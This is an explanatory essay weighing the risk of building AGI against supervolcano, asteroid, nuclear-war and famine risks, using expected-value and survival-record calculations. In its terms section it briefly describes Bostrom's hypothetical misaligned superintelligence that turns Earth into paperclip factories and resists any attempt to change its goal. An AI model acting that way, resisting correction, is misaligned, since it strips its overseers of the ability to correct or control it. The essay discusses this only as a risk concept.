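# Is Building AGI Worth the Risk, Given Supervolcanoes, War and Resource Depletion?

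## The question and the argument for building AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The same system could design a vaccine, argue a court case and audit a company's accounts. Much of the debate over whether to build it concerns the danger from AGI itself. But humanity also faces dangers that have little to do with AI, such as supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and resource depletion, and a safe AGI might protect people against them. Does building AGI raise or lower the expected value of the future when those dangers are counted too?

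People on both sides argue in these terms. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. It records five speakers who held that superintelligent AI would solve threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. On the wider theme of whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, it counts 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones.

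### Terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in practically every field. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), it was smart in only one narrow domain, and not vastly better than the best humans even there. Bostrom also thought that AI might go from human-level to superintelligent in days rather than years, which is why arguments about AGI so often depend on what a superintelligence could do.

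An aligned AGI reliably does what its overseers intend and does not act against people. Bostrom gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one, if the survivors rebuilt. The difference matters here because several of the dangers that people cite in favour of AGI are much more likely to kill millions than to end humanity. Below, "background risk" means the existential risk from everything other than AGI.

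The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A dam with a 90% chance of saving 100 lives and a 10% chance of a collapse that kills 500 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40 lives saved. The simplest way to score humanity's future is to assign 1 to a future without an existential catastrophe and 0 to a future with one, so the expected value is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. This scoring is crude because it ignores deaths in global catastrophes that aren't existential and treats all futures without an existential catastrophe as equally good.

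A disaster's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of a barn burning down is 1%, the barn has only about a 60% chance of still standing after 50 years.

State risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody deflects them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Humanity takes a transition risk once, when it passes from one condition to another, and deploying the first AGI is the standard example. How well people have prepared for the transition matters much more than how many years it takes. Bostrom calls this kind of risk "step risk", and Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces the name "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord.

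### Bostrom's argument and his later doubts

Bostrom's 2003 paper makes a short, influential case for building superintelligence early. If superintelligence is feasible, he reasoned, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the risk whatever it does now. A superintelligence could also help reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the danger from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. He concluded that total risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

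Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if humanity faces it without the help of superintelligence, and that superintelligence carries a 20% chance. Suppose also that a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the danger from nanotechnology to 1%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%. So taking the larger risk first can be safer, provided that surviving it reduces the smaller risk and surviving the smaller risk doesn't reduce the larger one.

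The argument fails if rushing to build superintelligence first raises its risk from 20% to 30%. In the same calculation, the chance of survival then falls to 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69%, which is worse than letting nanotechnology come first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the more general objection that reordering leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" are in tension, and the 2003 paper does not work out how much of one to give up for the other.

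In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put much more weight on care. He still thought the order of arrival mattered, but he gave several reasons to expect the transition to become safer over the decades, chiefly that researchers would have longer to work out how to control such a system. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises his view that the state risks of humanity's present situation are low compared with the transition risk from AI. If that is right, a decade's delay adds little background risk and may allow a good deal of preparation.

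The same notes raise an unusual objection to calling the state risks low. There are about 10²² detectable stars, but nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. Some obstacle, known as the Great Filter, must stop nearly every star from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If the filter lies ahead of humanity, some disaster probably awaits. A runaway superintelligence is a poor candidate, because it would spread through space as visibly as the civilisation that built it. Other dangers would then deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them, especially those that could strike before AGI arrives. The inference is fragile, because the filter may well be the origin of life, which humanity's ancestors passed long ago, and because, as one reader of the notes replied, an AI might destroy a civilisation without then spreading through space.

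In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares humanity with a person who does not age. Such a person would still die in an accident eventually, and could live a million years only by reducing the yearly chance of one to almost nothing. Yudkowsky argues that a species with hydrogen bombs and laboratories able to make superviruses is in the same position, and that human institutions have never shown the competence to reduce the risk that far. He therefore looks to minds smarter than today's humans to do it, though he also calls them "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

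Yudkowsky's argument depends largely on its time scale. He grants that humanity as it is might survive another decade, or even another century, and denies only that it could last a million years. That is a reason to want better protection eventually, but not a reason to hurry.

### Four premises

The case for building AGI soon, as a protection against other dangers, needs all of the following:

1. Background risk is substantial.
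2. Aligned AGI would cut it sharply, and nothing else would do as well.
3. The risk AGI brings is smaller than the risk it removes.
4. Waiting does not make AGI safer faster than background risk accrues.

Whether background risk is substantial depends heavily on which dangers are included and on distinguishing existential catastrophes from global ones. Evidence that a great eruption could starve a tenth of humanity is important, but it does not establish that such an eruption belongs on the same scale as extinction.

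The claim that aligned AGI would reduce background risk is plausible but hard to establish. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that transformative AI could design vaccines and antidotes, enforce nuclear disarmament, or allow people to settle other planets. But such AI could also design deadly pathogens or facilitate nuclear escalation, and the paper concludes that the net effect is unclear in advance. Alignment removes only some of these worries. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop weaponry capable of disarming a nuclear power. A country that saw a rival about to acquire such weaponry would have a motive to strike first, even if the rival's AI did exactly what its overseers intended. Asteroid deflection, better vaccines and arms control can also reduce background risk without AGI, and any risk they remove no longer counts as a reason to build it.

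*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues, more radically, that the danger lies in general intelligence itself. Horseshoe crabs have persisted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and already face existential risks of their own making. Klotz infers that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' survival, and that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this weakness.

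The comparison is not quite fair, though. It sets one species against a group of related genera chosen because they survived, when most lineages without general intelligence have died out. Horseshoe crabs also have no way to deflect an asteroid. Still, Klotz makes a point that is often missing from the case for AGI. Most of the background risk that AGI is supposed to remove comes from inventions that general intelligence made possible, and an AGI that speeds up invention could produce more of them.

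Claiming that AGI brings less risk than it removes requires an estimate of both risks, and the evidence for them differs greatly in quality. Actuarial statistics exist for asteroid strikes but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, not for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* nonetheless judges the risk from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude above the background hazard rate. This doesn't settle premise 3, because it compares the risk of a transition with a rate per year. A transition risk has to be weighed against all the background risk that would accumulate over the period in question. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the accumulated risk takes about 105 years to reach 10%. Two people who agree on every estimate can therefore still disagree about the premise if one looks ten years ahead and the other looks a thousand.

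Premise 4 compares how fast safety work lowers the risk from AGI with how fast background risk accumulates in the meantime. It can be false even if the other three are true.

### Never or later

The question "Is AGI worth the risk?" doesn't specify whether the alternative to building AGI now is never building it or building it later, and the answer can differ between the two. The first three premises are relevant to choosing between now and never, while the choice between now and later depends on the fourth.

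In another invented case, humanity without AGI faces a background risk of 0.2% a year. An AGI built today has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and if it does not, it ends the background risk. Twenty more years of safety work would lower the 20% chance to 10%. The table gives the chance that humanity gets through the next 200 years.

| Choice | Calculation | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for 200 years |
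|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 0.998²⁰⁰ | 67% |
| Build it now | 0.80 | 80% |
| Build it in 20 years | 0.998²⁰ × 0.90 | 86.5% |

Building now comes out 13 percentage points better than never building, but more than six points worse than building in twenty years. Waiting twenty years exposes humanity to about 4% in background risk, but halves a much larger danger. The first two rows alone would favor building at once, because they leave out the option of waiting.

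Waiting twenty years is better than building now only if it brings the risk from AGI below about 17%. If the field progressed too slowly to do that, the delay would make things worse. If the background risk were 1% a year instead of 0.2%, the wait itself would be dangerous enough to make building now the better choice, at 80% against roughly 74%.

The comparison with never building depends just as much on the time horizon. Over 50 years, never building AGI gives humanity a 90% chance of survival in this example, which is better than the 80% from building now. The two options are equal at about 111 years. Over a long enough period, never building is always worse, because any constant background risk, however small, eventually wipes out a species that does nothing about it. This makes never building a very easy alternative for an advocate of AGI to argue against. Under these assumptions, even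 an AGI with a 95% chance of killing everyone would be the better option over a long enough period.

People debating AGI often confuse the two baselines, never building it and building it later. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections people raise to a slowdown, the claim that humanity would then never build powerful AI and would die when the sun swallows the Earth. This answers someone who wants no AGI ever, but someone who wants it twenty or even two hundred years later can agree with it. Some of the fiercest opponents of building superintelligence now seem to want it later rather than never. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Bostrom observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

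Bostrom's 2026 paper updates his 2003 argument and treats the two comparisons separately. He objects to likening AGI to Russian roulette, because the player could safely put the gun down, whereas humanity has no risk-free option. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, preventing death from disease and old age is a major potential benefit of AGI. His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and launching comes out better even at very high levels of risk. His second model allows a later launch. In that model, it is best to launch at once if the initial risk is low and to wait if it is higher, though usually for less than ten years.

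In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and considers the paper's subject relevant to his own chances of reaching 65.

The opening step of the 2003 argument also looks different once the baselines are separated. If someone will eventually build superintelligence whatever anyone decides, then never building it is not an option. It no longer matters whether the risk AGI brings is smaller than the risk it removes, because humanity will face the transition risk in any case. In the example, the 67% row drops out of the table, leaving a choice between 80% now and 86.5% in twenty years.

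## Supervolcanoes, asteroids and the limit on natural extinction risk

*Homo sapiens* has lived with volcanic eruptions and asteroid strikes throughout its history of at least 200,000 years. A species that faced a high yearly chance of extinction would probably not have lasted that long. Humanity's age therefore limits how much natural disasters can add to background risk, and so how far they can support the premise that this risk is substantial.

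*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this limit using only how long humanity has survived, so the estimate covers all natural hazards together, including undiscovered ones.

### The limit from humanity's age

Suppose that natural extinction has the same chance, m, of happening each year. The chance of surviving a year is then 1 − m, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − m)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If m were 1 in a million, humanity would have had an 82% chance of lasting as long as it has. If m were 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about two in a billion.

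To get a limit from this, one has to decide how much luck to allow. Suppose the chance of surviving 200,000 years must be at least one in ten. For small m, (1 − m)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is very nearly e^(−200,000m), which equals 0.1 when 200,000m is about 2.3. That makes m about 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000. Someone more cautious might allow for one-in-a-million luck. Then 200,000m can be as high as 13.8, and m as high as about 1 in 14,000. A longer record gives a tighter limit:

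| Starting point | Length of record | Highest yearly risk, allowing one-in-ten luck | Highest yearly risk, allowing one-in-a-million luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The one-in-ten limit does not mean that there is a 10% chance of the true risk being above 1 in 87,000. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how plausible each value of m was before looking at the record. The limit isn't a best guess either, since a risk of one in a billion a year would also fit the record. For a best guess, *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) used a rule of thumb that puts the yearly chance of a failure that has never happened in n years at 1/(3n).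 For 200,000 years, that is 1 in 600,000.

The limit from the genus *Homo* is ten times tighter because the record is ten times longer, but it applies to the extinction of the whole genus. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, so a single species can be more vulnerable than its genus. Several species of *Homo*, including the Neanderthals, have died out.

A more serious worry is survivorship bias. Species that die out early never do this calculation, so any species that does it will find that it has survived, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues respond by considering how long a record the survivors would find. Suppose that the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 1,000 and that a species takes a million years, on average, to develop science. Nearly all such species die out first. The few exceptions develop science very early, typically after about 1,000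 years, so their record is about that long rather than 200,000 years. A long record is therefore evidence of low risk even when only survivors can examine it.

If science arrives through a single chance step, correcting for the bias loosens the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 53,000 at most. The correction is larger if science needs many steps in sequence. In the extreme case, science always takes 200,000 years to develop. Every species able to estimate its extinction risk would then have survived at least that long, so its survival would not be evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is indirect, because making art is very different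 from dating fossils.

Other species provide a better check, because humans can study them whether or not they survived. Even a high estimate for mammals gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. The median species among humanity's closest extinct relatives lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. All of these figures imply an annual extinction risk well below 1 in 87,000.

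The loosest limit in the table, 1 in 14,000 a year, adds up to 0.7% a century. The invented example in the previous section used a background risk of 0.2% a year, 28 times that yearly limit, so almost all of that risk would have to come from human activity. If people waited 20 years to build AGI, the natural extinction risk during the wait would be at most about 0.14%, or 0.002% using the limit from the genus, 1 in 870,000 a year. Natural risk matters much more over the million years that Yudkowsky had in mind. At the genus limit, humanity would have about a 32% chance of lasting that long.

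All of this assumes that natural hazards are no more dangerous to people now than they were to their ancestors. Checking that assumption requires looking at the hazards themselves.

### How often supervolcanoes erupt, and whom they harm

A super-eruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. The ash can cover much of a continent, but the main danger to people elsewhere is sulphur. An eruption can carry sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it forms sulphate droplets that stay up for months or years and reflect sunlight. Temperatures and rainfall drop, and harvests fail. Noy and Uher warn in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022) that a single freezing night in the growing season could destroy Asia's rice crop, and that a cooling of 3–4 °C would wipe out Canada's grain. If the world lost a whole growing season, the shortfall could easily exceed its food stocks.

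The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia was somewhat too small to count as a super-eruption, but it cooled the world by about 1 °C. Crops failed on several continents the following year, known as "the year without a summer", and food shortages and disease followed in Europe, the United States and China. The volcanologists Cassidy and Mani estimate in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions* that an eruption with significant global effects has about a 1 in 6 chance of happening this century. A rough model in *Volcanic winters have happened before* gives a similar result, with a 1 in 500 chance each year of a volcanic cooling of at least 1 °C over land, or about 18% a century. Much deeper coolings are far rarer in the model.

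Estimates of how often super-eruptions occur vary widely. Noy and Uher report that an older study put the average interval at 100,000 to 200,000 years, while Rougier and colleagues reduced it to about 17,000 years in 2018. The estimates differ largely because erosion removes old deposits and later ones bury them, so a simple count of known eruptions makes super-eruptions look rarer than they were. Rougier's team corrected for this. The recent record, which is more complete, also supports the shorter interval. Baum lists four eruptions in the last 100,000 years that reached the super-eruption threshold, in Indonesia, New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala, an average of one every 25,000 years.

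If the 17,000-year figure is right, the chance of a super-eruption this century is about 1 in 170, and *Homo sapiens* has already lived through about twelve of them. If each had had a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been 1 in 4,096. For the extinction risk from super-eruptions to stay below 1 in 87,000 a year, the limit from our species' survival record, no more than about one in five can be fatal to the species. With the limit from the genus, the share falls to about one in fifty.

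### What Toba did

The Toba volcano, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago in what was probably the largest eruption humans have witnessed. In the 1990s, some researchers proposed that it caused a volcanic winter and nearly wiped out humanity. In one later climate model, the cooling was 8–17 °C.

Later evidence counts strongly against this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological remains showing that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and genetic data showing no population crash in most great apes at that time. In a 2021 model, the parts of Africa where people lived cooled by less than 4 °C.

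Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, followed the aftermath season by season using mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. The mud contains a layer of Toba's ash 0.3 mm thick. Each year a dark layer settles on the lake bed in the wet months, followed by a pale one in the cool, dry season. The pale layer consists mostly of the shells of diatoms, algae that thrive when cooling and wind stir up nutrients from deeper water. The first pale layer after the ash fell was unusually thick compared with those of the preceding centuries, which indicates cooling. The next dark layer was thin, which indicates poor rains. The disturbance ended within about 18 months.

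The researchers estimated the cooling by comparing it with a natural cold spell that began around the same time and lasted for decades. That spell cannot have cooled the region by more than about 2 °C, because stronger cooling would have mixed the lake to the bottom and destroyed the fine layers. The chemical signal from Toba was about a quarter of the full range in the record, so they suggest the eruption cooled the region by at most about 0.5 °C. They conclude the eruption probably had no significant effect on people in Africa.

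This evidence comes from one lake near the equator, and the northern continents probably cooled more. The temperature estimate also assumes that the chemical signal rises in proportion to the cooling. But the short duration is hard to reconcile with a disaster that nearly killed everyone, at least in Africa.

Toba is less reassuring about other eruptions. Estimates of how much sulphur it put into the stratosphere range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, but ice cores suggest only about 200 million. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an eruption's effect on the climate depends more on the amount of sulphur, the latitude and the season than on its volume. An eruption smaller than Toba could therefore do more harm if it released more sulphur. The effect of the extra sulphur may be limited, however, because it makes the droplets grow larger, and larger droplets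 reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out of the air sooner.

### Asteroids

The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago, and probably killed off the dinosaurs, was about 10 km across. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and those at least 1 km across about once every 500,000 years. At that rate, the chance of an impact by an asteroid at least 1 km across this century would be 1 in 5,000. But astronomers have now tracked about 95% of asteroids that size, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) puts the remaining chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

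Most large asteroid impacts would leave many survivors, so the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of an impact. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that even a 10 km asteroid would leave some safe places on Earth. He therefore uses an object about 100 km across as his threshold for extinction, because it would have enough energy to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. People would see an asteroid that large centuries before it hit. A giant comet from the outer solar system could arrive with little warning, but Salotti puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next hundred years at about 1 in 450 billion.

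### Ord's estimates and Grilo's

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a co-author of the survival-record paper, put the existential risk from all natural causes except pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes. He meant his estimates to show only the right order of magnitude, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes. Vasco Grilo, in *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, considers them far too high.

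| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe in a century | Grilo: extinction in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300 billion |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 450 billion |

For asteroids and comets, the difference depends on how large an object would have to be to cause human extinction. Ord thinks that one like the dinosaur-killer would threaten it. Grilo uses Salotti's figure for giant comets, and so in effect assumes that nothing much smaller than 100 km would cause extinction. But Salotti chose a size that would almost certainly be enough, and a smaller one might be too. Famine and conflict after a 10 km impact might conceivably kill the survivors.

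Grilo estimates the risk of human extinction from a volcanic eruption at about 1 in 30 trillion a year. This is the product of three probabilities: a chance of about 1 in 74,000 a year of an eruption larger than Toba, a 0.25% chance that such an eruption would cool the surface by at least 5 °C, and a one-in-a-million chance that cooling that severe would kill everyone.

The 0.25% comes from multiplying two 5% chances, one for each of two ways a climate model might underestimate the cooling. This is correct only if the two errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, the figure could be up to 20 times higher. The one-in-a-million figure is even weaker, because Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which is little evidence of how people would cope with a sudden cooling of 5 °C.

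That last assumption accounts for most, but not all, of the gap between the two estimates. Even if a 5 °C cooling were certain to kill everyone, Grilo's other numbers would give a risk of 1 in 30 million a year, a thirtieth of Ord's. Ord's figure requires severe cooling to be more likely than Grilo thinks, or milder cooling to be able to cause a permanent collapse. Unlike Grilo's, Ord's estimate includes collapses from which humanity never recovers. Grilo thinks recovery would be extremely likely.

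The estimates also imply very different chances that a typical super-eruption would cause an existential catastrophe. If one happens every 17,000 years, the chance is about one in 60 on Ord's figure and about one in 1.7 billion on Grilo's. One in 60 is just within the limit from the genus *Homo*, but it looks high if Toba barely disturbed Africa. Grilo's figure is far more precise than the evidence allows. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction, which suggests that the risk is lower than Ord's figure, but not by how much.

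### Is a trading society more fragile than foragers?

For most of the 200,000 years in the survival record, people lived by hunting and gathering in small groups. They had no power grids, cities or crops. Baum argues that their survival is therefore little evidence of how modern civilisation would cope with the same hazards. The most recent super-eruption happened in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, before civilisation began about 10,000 years ago.

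The same solar storm can be far more dangerous to one society than to another. A storm like the one that disrupted telegraph systems in 1859 would not have harmed foragers. Today, it could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without electricity for five months, according to one worst-case estimate that Noy and Uher cite, although other researchers expect only brief outages.

Food is the main concern after an eruption. In a reply to Grilo, Cassidy agreed that eruptions alone are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but argued that global trade has created new weaknesses, because much of the world depends on a few grain-growing regions and countries that fear shortages may ban exports. Grilo answered that poverty is a major cause of famine and that people are now much richer. Grilo also roughly estimated that even Tambora killed only about 0.02% of the people then alive.

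Trade can also relieve a famine. Jehn and colleagues credit imports from Russia with averting famine in Europe after Tambora, although other accounts describe famine there. They found no place resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best across the widest range, but it would still need trade.

Dependence on trade probably raises a disaster's death toll more than it raises the risk of extinction. Eight billion people live in almost every climate on Earth, and some of them still grow their own food. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill subsistence farmers and remote islanders as well as people in cities. They have more knowledge and better tools than the foragers who survived earlier eruptions, and there are ways to produce food without much sunlight. Baum points out that this could change if subsistence farming disappeared.

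If modern conditions do make extinction more likely, they would have to raise the risk by a large factor before natural hazards mattered much to the case for AGI. To reach 1% a century, natural extinction risk would have to be at least nine times the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, or 87 times the limit based on the genus Homo. Permanent collapse is harder to rule out, because the record of foragers provides no evidence about it. Baum and Ord disagree about how likely survivors would be to rebuild, and there has been no worldwide collapse of civilisation to provide direct evidence.

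A natural event might also do most of its damage by setting off a human-caused disaster. Small asteroids explode with the force of nuclear weapons every few years or decades, usually without hurting anyone. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an asteroid or meteor prompted some kind of military reaction. If a government mistook such an explosion for an attack, an asteroid far too small to threaten humanity directly could start a nuclear war.

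## Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on our estimate of the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, but it provides almost no evidence about dangers that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. Repeating the previous section's calculation with eighty years instead of 200,000, and the same allowance for one-in-ten luck, gives a maximum yearly risk of about 1 in 35 rather than 1 in 87,000. A species facing a yearly risk of 1 in 35 would have an even chance of dying out within 25 years, so this limit rules out almost no estimate that anyone holds. The record for engineered pathogens is shorter still, because biologists learned to splice genes only in the 1970s.

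Analysts usually estimate the risk of extinction from nuclear war by breaking the path to it into steps: a war starts, it grows large, burning cities send up enough soot to cool the planet, harvests fail, and the famine leaves no survivors, or none who can rebuild.

### How likely is a nuclear war?

An inadvertent nuclear war is one that starts through a false alarm, an accident or a misreading of the other side's intentions. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* (Wilson, Valler and colleagues, 2023) cites two estimates of the annual chance of such a war, one of 1% and another of 0.3% to 3%. Over twenty years, the chance would be about 6% at 0.3% a year and about 46% at 3%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 mildly favours the lower end, since the chance of eighty years without an inadvertent one would be 79% at 0.3% a year and 9% at 3%. Wilson and colleagues warn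 that the estimates may now be too low, because some nuclear states are modernising their arsenals and Russia has invaded Ukraine.

The largest survey of specialists produced lower figures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-run questions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. These figures include deliberate wars but leave out any war that kills fewer than 10 million people, which may partly explain why they are lower.

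Specialists have given much higher estimates in the past. In a 2005 survey, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. No attack occurred, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong.

Forecasters disagree partly because they don't agree on which past events to count. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated various risks to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, some participants started from one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Others started from zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than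 a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. One team found that this choice could change an estimate tenfold or more.

Near misses make the risk of nuclear war harder to estimate. Some forecasters listed the known close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and estimated how likely each was to end in war. But governments may still be keeping some incidents secret, and nobody knows how close the known ones came.

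Arms control has weakened since the 2024 survey. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and could be extended only once, which the two governments had already done. The world's stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins now put it at about 12,500, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian. But they also point to harsher nuclear rhetoric and new technology that could upset the balance between the powers.

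The survey's median expert saw a 25% chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. A violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the experts gave that only a 5% chance. They also thought six practical policies, including a secure crisis line between leaders, could together halve the risk. They saw only a 15% chance of governments setting up the crisis line.

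### From war to famine

A nuclear war need not be large. Community estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2024 implied that if a nuclear attack killed anyone before 2050, there would be a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. By these estimates, such a war would probably use under 1% of the world's warheads.

Even a war of that size could affect the global food supply. Burning cities produce black soot. If fires carry it into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it can block sunlight for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, scientists had studied blast and fallout for decades before they recognised this danger in the early 1980s.

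The main study of famine after a nuclear war is a 2022 paper by Lili Xia and colleagues, which combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. *Nuclear Famine* (2022), a report by IPPNW, a physicians' group that campaigns for disarmament, sets out the paper's scenarios. In the smallest, India and Pakistan detonate 100 weapons of about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and famine kills another 260 million people by the end of the second year. More than 2 billion people could starve after larger wars between the two countries, even with less than 3% of the world's nuclear arsenal used. More than 5 billion could starve after a war between the United States and Russia with about 4,400 detonations and 150 million tonnes of soot.

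In the model behind these death tolls, people adapt very little. Farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and nobody scales up foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms or seaweed. People would probably do both in a real famine, although a war that wrecked ports and power grids would make that harder.

Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a limited nuclear exchange and found that the amount would be much smaller than older work suggested, making serious global cooling very unlikely. Vasco Grilo, whose volcano estimates appear in the previous section, calculated that the two sides' results differ by a factor of 68 in the soot they imply per kiloton of explosive power aimed at cities. Giving both results equal weight, he expects about 390 million famine deaths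 in a war with more than about 1,000 detonations. His estimate would be about 47 million using only the Los Alamos result and about 3.2 billion using only the older one.

Nobody can test nuclear winter by experiment, and volcanoes are an imperfect guide because they put sulphate droplets into the atmosphere rather than soot. Some of the tournament's forecasters also distrusted the research because many nuclear-winter scientists have campaigned for arms control, though they admitted that the scientists may have started campaigning because their results frightened them. This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill, but it affects extinction estimates less because even the gloomier models leave many survivors.

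### From famine to extinction

Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, which is 1.7 million times lower than Ord's yearly figure.

| Step in Grilo's estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war in a given year | 1.31% |
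| If so, the world cannot produce enough food | 4.22% |
| If so, everyone dies | 1 in a million |
| Product of the three | 5.5 in 10 billion a year |
| After averaging with an estimate from past wars | 5.9 in a trillion a year |

The first two steps together give a 1 in 1,800 chance each year of a war that leaves the world short of food. This is 55 times higher than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, so these steps cause none of the gap. To match Ord's figure, about 1 in 55 such famines would have to end in extinction or permanent collapse. Grilo puts this share at 1 in a million, about 18,000 times lower. The averaging in the last row accounts for the remaining factor of about 93.

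Neither of Grilo's last two steps is well supported. The one-in-a-million figure is the same mammal-lifespan estimate that Grilo used for volcanoes, and it is no better a guide to famine after a war. The averaging uses a geometric mean, the square root of the product of two numbers, so a very low estimate can pull the result far down. Here the low estimate, 6 in 100 trillion, comes from the death tolls of past wars, hardly any of which involved nuclear weapons.

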